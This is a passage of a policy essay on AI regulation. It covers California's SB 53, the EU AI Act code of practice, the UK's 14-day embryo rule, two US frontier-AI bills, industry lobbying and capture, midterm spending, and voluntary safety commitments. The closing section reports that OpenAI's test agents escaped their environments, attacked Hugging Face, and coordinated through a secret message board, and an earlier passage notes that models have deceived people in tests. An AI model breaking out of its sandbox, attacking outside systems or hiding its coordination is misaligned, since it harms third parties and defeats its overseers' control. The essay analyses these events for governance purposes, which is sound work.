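He then asked three academic leaders for advice: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who led the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and finished in June. The group recommended that developers disclose more about safety, that outsiders verify their claims, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. It also advised combining compute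 with other measures when setting thresholds.

Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, which began as a modest bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, drawing on the group's report, he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

The final version of SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It also left out the audits that an earlier version would have required from 2030, even though the experts had favoured outside verification. Wiener gained a law that the governor would sign and that other states could copy. The law also requires California's technology department to advise the legislature each year from 2027 on whether to update the definitions.

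The working group made agreement easier by shifting the dispute from liability to disclosure, where the two sides were closer. It did not settle whether a state should ever forbid the release of a model. That idea and others from SB 1047 have since reappeared in other legislation. Illinois requires audits, and Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to remain able to shut down their systems.

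### Brussels writes a law, a code and a delay

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by its use, with strict rules for high-risk purposes such as hiring and policing. It hardly dealt with models that can serve almost any purpose. Member states began to add rules for these in 2022, and Parliament went further after the success of ChatGPT. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving the most capable models to self-regulation. The compromise reached a month later stated the duties briefly in the law and left the details to a code of practice.

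It helps to write such a code with developers, who know which tests are practical and are more likely to follow rules they helped to draft. Independent scientists and campaigners can spot omissions that favour companies. But most campaign groups, unlike companies, cannot pay people to attend every meeting. A company that dislikes the final code can also refuse to sign it.

The AI Office began the work in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, among them developers, academics, authors' organisations and civil society groups. Independent experts, including Bengio, led four working groups and wrote the drafts. Participants commented on three drafts, and model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The comments led to changes. In the third draft, for instance, the chairs moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks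 signatories might consider.

The code was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does.

The code's central safety rules take an if-then form. A signatory sets levels of risk in advance, usually based on what a model can do, and commits to safeguards for each. The AI Office can encourage revisions as methods improve, without another vote in Parliament, so a law proposed in 2021 could still be useful for governing the models of 2025.

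The high-risk rules fared worse because they relied on technical standards that European standards bodies had not finished. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would start the duties some months after the standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which give companies certainty and do not reward delay. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. They postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

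The EU amended its AI law in eight months, much less time than it took to write, though critics can fairly object that it moved quickly only to postpone requirements. The EU had left details to a code of practice and to technical standards, but only the code was ready in time. One likely reason is that a single office ran the drafting of the code against a deadline, while the standards bodies had to build consensus among many national members.

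### The 14-day limit

Britain has an older example of rules written before a technology matured. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born there in 1978, and people worried about what scientists might do with human embryos in the laboratory. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and the embryologist Anne McLaren, and it invited evidence from churches, scientists and the public.

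The scientists explained that at about 15 days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee could not derive a moral rule from this, and members disagreed about what an embryo was owed. They needed a line that everyone could recognise, and in 1984 most of them recommended allowing research up to 14 days under a statutory licensing body. The report printed dissents from three members who opposed all research on embryos and four more who opposed creating embryos for research.

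Parliament nearly banned embryo research. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill to do so, but the bill ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body that year, and researchers spent the next five years explaining the work's value to MPs and the public. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research within the limit.

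The law that followed divides decisions among Parliament, ministers and a regulator. Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into the statute, so only Parliament can change it. Ministers can widen the permitted purposes of research through regulations that both houses approve, as they did for stem cells in 2001. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which began work in 1991, licenses and inspects each project. Its chair and at least half of its other members must come from outside medicine and embryo research. A dispute about one laboratory can therefore go to the regulator without reopening the moral question.

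It helped that the 14-day limit on growing human embryos was proposed in 1984, when nobody could keep one alive in a dish for nearly that long. Laboratories came close to the limit only in 2016, so for three decades it reassured the public while barely restricting research. The regulator has since proposed extending it to 28 days.

AI differs from embryo research in ways that weaken the precedent:

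- Anyone can count to 14 days, but experts dispute how to measure what a model can do.
- An embryo stays in a licensed laboratory, while anyone can copy a published model across borders.
- British embryologists depended on public funds and hospitals, much like the biologists who paused recombinant DNA work, and AI developers do not.
- Eight years passed between the committee's appointment and the Act, and the science had barely reached the limit 26 years later. AI will not wait that long.

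The layers would still suit AI. A legislature could write one clear prohibition into law, let ministers adjust its scope with a vote, and leave individual cases to a regulator with a majority of outsiders. Such a prohibition is easiest to pass before any business depends on what it bans. There may be little time left to do this for a rule against letting AI systems train their successors without human approval.

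### Two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act lets companies build frontier models unless an official stops them, while the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act makes them stop until an official lets them continue.

| | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bill numbers | H.R. 9925 | H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 |
| Model threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Who writes the details | Under secretary at the Commerce Department | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
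| Checks on developers | Yearly audits; licensed verifiers for the largest | Plans submitted before development; approval before release |
| Time limits | Emergency orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | Pause lasts until the department has staff and rules; ban is permanent |
| Main penalties | Up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Up to 20 years in prison; 10-year ban from the industry |

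The FRONTIER Act goes further than the state laws. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would be a reportable incident even if nobody had yet been harmed. The break-in at Australia's Medicare might qualify, depending on how officials interpreted "loss of control". Fines would also accumulate daily, so a large developer that went without a required audit for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

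The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation with a federal licence. Fathom, which supports this approach, expects a competitive market of verifiers. Because developers would choose which verifier to hire, verifiers could also compete by being lenient. The under secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond the loss of its business.

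A verifier would have to judge whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an "acceptable" level. The bill defines a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $500 billion and has a 4 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $400 billion, so the model passes. Many people would reject that trade-off, especially if the benefits went to someone else. Dahl's argument implies that experts alone should not make this choice, yet the bill leaves much of it to a private firm.

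The bill's weakest point is its emergency power, because the Secretary of Commerce is the only federal official who could use it to restrict a frontier model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act. The bill's defenders can reply that audits, incident reports and verification would continue whoever held the office, and would leave a record that made inaction embarrassing. This is a good reply for dangers that develop slowly enough for Congress and the press to respond, but a poor one for imminent dangers.

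The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act leaves much less to discretion. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that under the act nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model, or deploy an unreleased one, until the new department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. Meta's published Llama 3.1 model is above the threshold for coverage, so a university that adapted it for medical research during this pause would break the law. Read literally, the act would even stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw.

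The definition of superintelligence has also changed. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released before the bill was introduced, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as well. According to The Standard, the introduced version covers AI that surpasses humans in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says include the capacity to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Researchers have already seen models deceive people in tests, so a strict regulator could apply a ban on future superintelligence to products already on sale.

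The strongest objection is that the United States would stop while others continued. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The sponsors reply that the bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls in the meantime. They could add that if America leads China by a wide margin, as President Trump says, it could pause briefly without losing its lead.

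But nobody can say how long the pause would last, because its end depends on Congress funding a department and the Senate confirming its leaders. After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, senators who disliked it refused to confirm any director for three years. Under the ban bill, senators who wanted to stop AI could use the same tactic to prolong the pause.

Neither bill had become law by December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). After the Hugging Face break-in, a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems and have a committee vote on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act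 on AI before its election recess (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Trahan is rewriting it, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would let stricter state laws stand, widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. She released an outline on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text had not yet been released. The ban bill is with one committee in each chamber, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants it at the top of the Democratic agenda in January.

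Since the sponsors have to reintroduce both bills, they could fix the worst faults with little extra work. The FRONTIER Act could let the under secretary lower the compute threshold as well as raise it. It could also suspend a model for a week after a verifier's warning, unless the Secretary gave written reasons for leaving it in use. The ban bill could exempt safety fixes and end the pause on a fixed date unless Congress voted to extend it.

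## Dealing with industry influence and political deadlock

The companies that these bills would regulate will try to change them before anyone votes. Legislators have to separate advice that corrects mistakes from advice that only makes the rules cheaper to follow, and then find enough votes while Congress and the White House disagree about how far to regulate.

### How companies influence AI policy

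Regulatory capture happens when policy favours the industry it is meant to govern. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make it more likely, all of which apply to AI: fast technical change, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. The public is also harder to organise than an industry because each person has less at stake. If a weak rule saved one developer $100 million and cost the public $100 million, spread across 200 million people, each person would lose only 50 cents, while the developer could afford a team of lobbyists.

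Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. The counts reflect what a small group of specialists worry about and don't measure how much each channel changes policy.

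Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials take up and which solutions they consider. Belsunces Gonçalves's claim that AGI forecasts serve the industry is about agenda-setting. If a company persuades officials to see AI mainly as a race with China, they will think a slow licensing system is unwise even before anyone proposes one.

Public records give a partial measure of AI lobbying. OpenAI reported that its federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, though on many subjects besides AI. American filings give totals and broad topics, but not who met whom. The European Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, could count 97 meetings about AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations,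 12 with civil society and one with academics. These counts show whose arguments officials heard most often, though not whether the arguments persuaded them.

People also move between companies and government. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the American testing centre in 2024, and the centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. These moves spread knowledge and create useful contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying partly for access.

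Officials who lack their own experts also depend on companies to explain the technology. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites the example of a white paper in which OpenAI suggested a narrow reading of the high-risk rules for general-purpose systems to European regulators. Legal scholars call it "information capture" when companies gain control by submitting more technical material than anyone else can handle.

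Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence cited in public comments to American federal agencies. The comments concerned 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI that had led to a government response. From 13,698 comments, they removed very short ones, duplicates and unusable attachments, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society cited significantly more research and legal sources.

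The study is good evidence that companies do not get their way by submitting large amounts of research in public comments. It provides little evidence about private meetings, where a developer can describe its own unpublished results without citing anything. Tran and colleagues also mention an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A company that can either file a comment or meet the official who writes the draft would be sensible to ask for the meeting.

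### Money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a political fund with no limit on its election spending, started in August 2025. It followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily in 2024 to elect friendly candidates. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the fund's advertisements would cover subjects such as immigration and the economy, even if that meant not mentioning AI. Supporters of stricter rules set up a rival, Public First.

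| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
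| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The sums raised come from a Scripps News review of federal election filings, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which relied on Public First's own figure for what the group spent. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state contests. Both sides depended largely on money from AI companies, their executives and their investors.

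Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates held safe seats. It and Public First fought hardest over a June primary in Manhattan, which Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, so money alone can't explain the result.

Despite this victory, the group had setbacks. Brockman had already given $25 million, but he withdrew a planned gift of another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. The group spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina. It also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Meanwhile, Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's safety law, and Manny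 Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

The Intercept calculated in late October that the two largest AI networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, as HR NEWS (2026) reports in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. Research supports this focus on primaries. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and found that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people chose in general elections was about zero. Primary voters, by contrast, cannot rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates.

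Donations probably matter more after the election. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when they learned the visitors were donors. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may also decide not to sponsor an AI bill. This effect is the hardest to measure because no election filing would record the decision.

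### Why developers should still have a say

Governments would write worse rules if they excluded developers. Read literally, the pause in the superintelligence ban would block safety fixes, a problem an engineer could have quickly pointed out to the ban's sponsors.

A company that asks for regulation may be sincere even if it also stands to benefit. On the day President Trump signed an order on frontier models in June, OpenAI published a paper calling for mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had both real safety concerns and business reasons, because such tests would favour large, well-funded developers and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. The prisoner's dilemma between developers gives a cautious one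 a sincere reason to want a binding law.

The worry that regulation will help large companies shut out small ones is weaker for New York's law, which spares smaller developers its heaviest duties, than for a licence that every developer would need. Legislators can also look at how a company responds to an actual bill, including whether it still supports the bill after they add penalties.

Selfish motives can produce a good law. In 2019 Idaho required public access to the data behind software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, which gave defendants a way to see what the software was doing. A trade group for companies that insure bail bonds helped draft the bill because the software threatened their business.

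### Telling participation from capture

As the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued, a rule that suits an industry isn't proof of regulatory capture, because it may suit everyone else too. Evidence about how officials reached the decision is more useful. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is a good case to examine. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and it sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

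| Test | What happened with Order 14409 |
|---|---|
| Could outsiders read what companies asked for? | No. Their objections became known through press reports |
| Did critics see the draft when companies did? | No. Officials reviewed the resulting framework with companies in August but did not publish it |
| Did officials publish evidence for the change? | The order gives no reason for choosing 30 days |
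| Did the rule move towards what companies wanted? | Yes. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, and an early unsigned one was mandatory |
| Have officials overruled the companies when it mattered? | Yes. In June they used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market |

The first four answers point towards capture. Companies had argued that a longer review would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and they got a shorter one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology, Fortune (2026) reported. Officials had good reason to classify the test questions, since hackers could learn from them, but that doesn't explain why they withheld the whole framework.

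The 30 days have another plausible explanation. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Those opposed to regulation might have wanted a short review even if no company had called. The export controls also show that the government was willing to hurt a leading developer.

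The evidence shows that the companies had privileged access, but not that they decided the outcome. Dated drafts and a list of meetings would help settle whether they did. If the 90 days became 30 soon after developers made a round of calls, capture would be the likelier explanation.

Secrecy can also hurt the companies. The order has officials help choose which partners get a model early but sets no criteria. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who fears that an administration could use such powers against companies it has quarrelled with. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company had sued.

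### Two voluntary promises

Companies often make safety commitments while legislators are still debating. In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) later scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Outsiders could not tell whether any of these companies had good security that they had not disclosed.

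In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The company would instead publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

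That argument is reasonable for one company, but the new condition would achieve very little if every developer adopted it. At most one company can be well ahead of all the others, so at most one would have to pause. No company would have to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The episode is strong evidence that a pause needs to bind several companies at once, as *Pacing the Frontier* argued five months later.

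Anthropic at least made the change in public, because it had published the policy. New York's law would not have prevented the change, since developers there may also weaken their frameworks if they publish and justify doing so.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which came out of a meeting on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. Five of the seven companies that Toner had named as pursuing AGI therefore took part.

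The document is one page long and has four layers:

1. Controls inside the company to monitor what models can do, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep models from entering systems they should not.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

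Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one company's auditor could run easier tests than another's. Each auditor's report goes to the company's own board. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which the government might later turn into law.

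On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which gives it until about 1 February 2027 if the count began that day. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

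The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the six companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

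Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies make their announcements on time, which is an improvement on a promise without dates. If all six hire auditors by the end of December, they will be a year ahead of Illinois's compulsory audits. But the auditors may start before the minimum standards exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves. A company that misses a date faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which may be enough pressure while the White House is paying attention.

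### Pre-emption and divided government

The main obstacle to a federal AI law is disagreement over pre-emption, in which a national law or order displaces state or local rules. Companies say they can't follow 50 different sets of rules. Supporters of state laws reply that there is no comparable federal law to replace them, so pre-emption would mean deregulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

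The president then tried to act without Congress. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order he signed that December, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depended largely on judges and on how badly states wanted the money. New York and Illinois still went ahead with their own AI laws.

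Order 14409 is narrower than people on both sides have suggested. It doesn't displace any state law. Its clause on licensing states only that nothing in that section authorizes officials to create a licence, although National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls it an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing. Congress could still require a licence by law, but the president could veto the bill.

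From January, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. An industry group that did badly at the polls can therefore still block most bills with the support of 41 senators or the president.

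If Congress stays deadlocked, developers avoid new federal duties, but state laws stay in force and more states can add their own. Neither developers nor supporters of regulation can get what they want alone, so they could agree to federal safety duties in exchange for displacing some state laws. The three-year clause in Trahan and Obernolte's June draft was an offer of this kind. Such a deal would be fair only if the federal duties were at least as strong as the state ones they replaced and took effect on the day those were displaced. If the federal duties started later, developers would get their half of the deal immediately while the public waited for an agency to write rules.

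WPXI quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, who suggests that Democrats look for overlap with the legislative framework the White House published in March. That framework covers children's safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI. A bill on those subjects might well pass, but it could do almost nothing to regulate frontier models.

### How AI policy became partisan

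AI was not always a party issue. In late 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, as a follow-up to the email experiment on expert information. They wrote to 7,355 legislators and received replies from 129, in 44 states. Among those who replied, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed more on how to regulate, with 67 per cent of Democrats preferring formal rules, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

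Fewer than 2 per cent replied, and those who did may have cared more about AI than their colleagues. The researchers therefore also read the debates and testimony on laws that had passed in three states. They identified four things that can set off a partisan fight: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which older political argument it becomes part of.

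Illinois has seen both cooperation and conflict between the parties over hiring rules. In 2019, both parties backed a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, a proposal to make some employers report the race of applicants and hires drew Republican opposition, even though it had no means of enforcement.

In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, ten insurance associations were among its critics, and no academics testified. The next year, a stricter bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and the police, who would use the technology, were divided. This suggests independent experts can help win votes from both parties, but the bills also covered different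 subjects, and Republicans find it easier to target government agencies than private insurers.

Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Some Democrats accepted a notice requirement as a first step, while some Republicans may have accepted it to head off anything stronger. The same could be true of transparency laws for frontier models. Their study covers only laws that passed, all from before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how often party conflict killed a bill. Sponsors can still learn from it that a bill confined to loss of control of AI agents, a new problem not yet associated with either party, has a better chance than one that also covers data centres, hiring bias and policing.

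### What might reduce capture

The easiest remedy is to publish officials' contacts with companies. An agency could list each meeting on AI policy, who attended and any text that a company proposed. The European figures exist only because the Commission publishes its meetings, and a similar list would have made Order 14409 much easier to judge. However, disclosure does not correct an imbalance. Commission officials continued to meet mostly with industry even though their meetings were public.

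Public funding for expertise directly addresses legislators' dependence on industry. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that state legislators with fewer resources of their own were more likely to copy model bills from ALEC, a group that brings companies and conservative legislators together. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect of part-time legislators with no staff. The obstacle to such funding is political, since in the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republican support for increasing government capacity and expertise in AI was 31 percentage points lower than Democratic support. New York's charge on large developers is one way around this, provided that the companies can't bargain over what they owe.

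Balanced panels can stop one interest from controlling the advice a government receives. Britain's embryo regulator, for example, must include a certain share of outsiders. But a seat doesn't guarantee influence. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, wrote in 2019 that he had helped draft "red lines" for uses Europe should never allow, and that the phrase disappeared from the final guidelines after others objected. Panels should therefore publish dissents, and their academic members should disclose any money from AI companies.

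Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a regulator and the industry. The study of senators' former staff suggests this could help, because contacts lose value when the people in office change. But a long ban on all industry work would drive away scarce specialists, a drawback shared by the 12-month rule that California dropped for AI auditors. Restricting only lobbying makes more sense. Senior American officials already have to wait a year before lobbying their old agency, and Congress could extend that to two years for AI while leaving them free to take technical jobs.

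Only some of these remedies need a new law. In January, the chair of a congressional committee could start publishing the committee's meetings with AI companies and inviting independent scientists to every hearing on a frontier AI bill. Neither step would require Republican votes or the president's signature.

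## Preparing for emergencies and coordinating between countries

Even if Congress passes a good law, some AI systems will probably still cause harm. Companies and governments will then have to work out what happened and respond, perhaps within hours. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far of how they might cope, although the damage was limited.

### The Hugging Face incident, date by date

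While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards, the models got into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only internally. New York will require public reports on newly released models, but those reports would not have covered that model.

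| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public learned at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May | The behaviour behind the breach emerged at OpenAI | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | That someone had broken in |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | Nothing new |
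| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | Whose agents they were |
| 5 August | OpenAI spoke at a security conference | That the agents had worked together through a secret message board |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training | That the company was holding back its latest models |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports | A detailed account of the attack |

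Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. By then, a week had passed since the attack ended. OpenAI went public a day later, so a 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's would have made little difference. The delay occurred because OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the behaviour to more than two months before the breach. Someone at OpenAI with the authority to stop the tests at the first such sign might have prevented the attack. After the attack, a named contact at each large developer, required to search the company's logs the same day, could have shortened the wait for an answer.

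METR and Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for their 91-page analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the early warning signs and the week it took OpenAI to identify its own agents. The outside evidence is therefore stronger on what the agents did than on what the company's staff knew and when.

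IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and notes that the company's 37-page report does not settle which standards the whole industry should adopt. A company can fix its own monitoring after an incident like this, but it has to work out with Hugging Face, cloud providers and governments what each of them should do next time.

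### Whether the incident changed policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible incident that moves an issue up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland studied the effects of oil spills, earthquakes and other disasters in *After Disaster* (1997). He added that such events are rare, cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, and become known to the public and officials at about the same time. The Hugging Face incident mostly fits this description, though nobody died and the story came out in pieces over six weeks.

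A policy change can reasonably be traced to the incident if it came afterwards, addresses the same failing, and has supporters who cite the incident as a reason. Several responses meet these criteria, though none is a new binding rule. OpenAI tightened its own safeguards, Senator Hawley opened an investigation into the company, and Representative Subramanyam proposed adding containment rules to the FRONTIER Act. The UN's scientific panel devoted its first brief to the incident.

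The July breach probably influenced the White House accord of 29 September, though nobody can say how much. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and its promised controls are partly meant to prevent similar break-ins. But other incidents with AI agents also happened over the summer, and the accord covers other risks too.

Other measures followed the breach but were already planned. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) points out that President Trump's June order had already scheduled the August process for reviewing frontier models. California's legislators had also drafted their September audit laws before the breach.

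Five months is a short time to judge by. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 led to the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, so members had drafts ready when the spill ended the deadlock. If a worse AI incident occurs in 2027, the bills already in circulation will probably shape the response, which is a good reason to fix their faults beforehand.

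### Why nobody pays for a joint plan

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and say little about what everyone should do when it fails. Planning for failure matters because small risks add up. As a rough illustration, suppose each of ten developers has a 99 per cent chance of getting through any given year without a serious failure, independently of the other developers and of other years. The chance that all ten get through ten years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so at least one serious failure is more likely than not.

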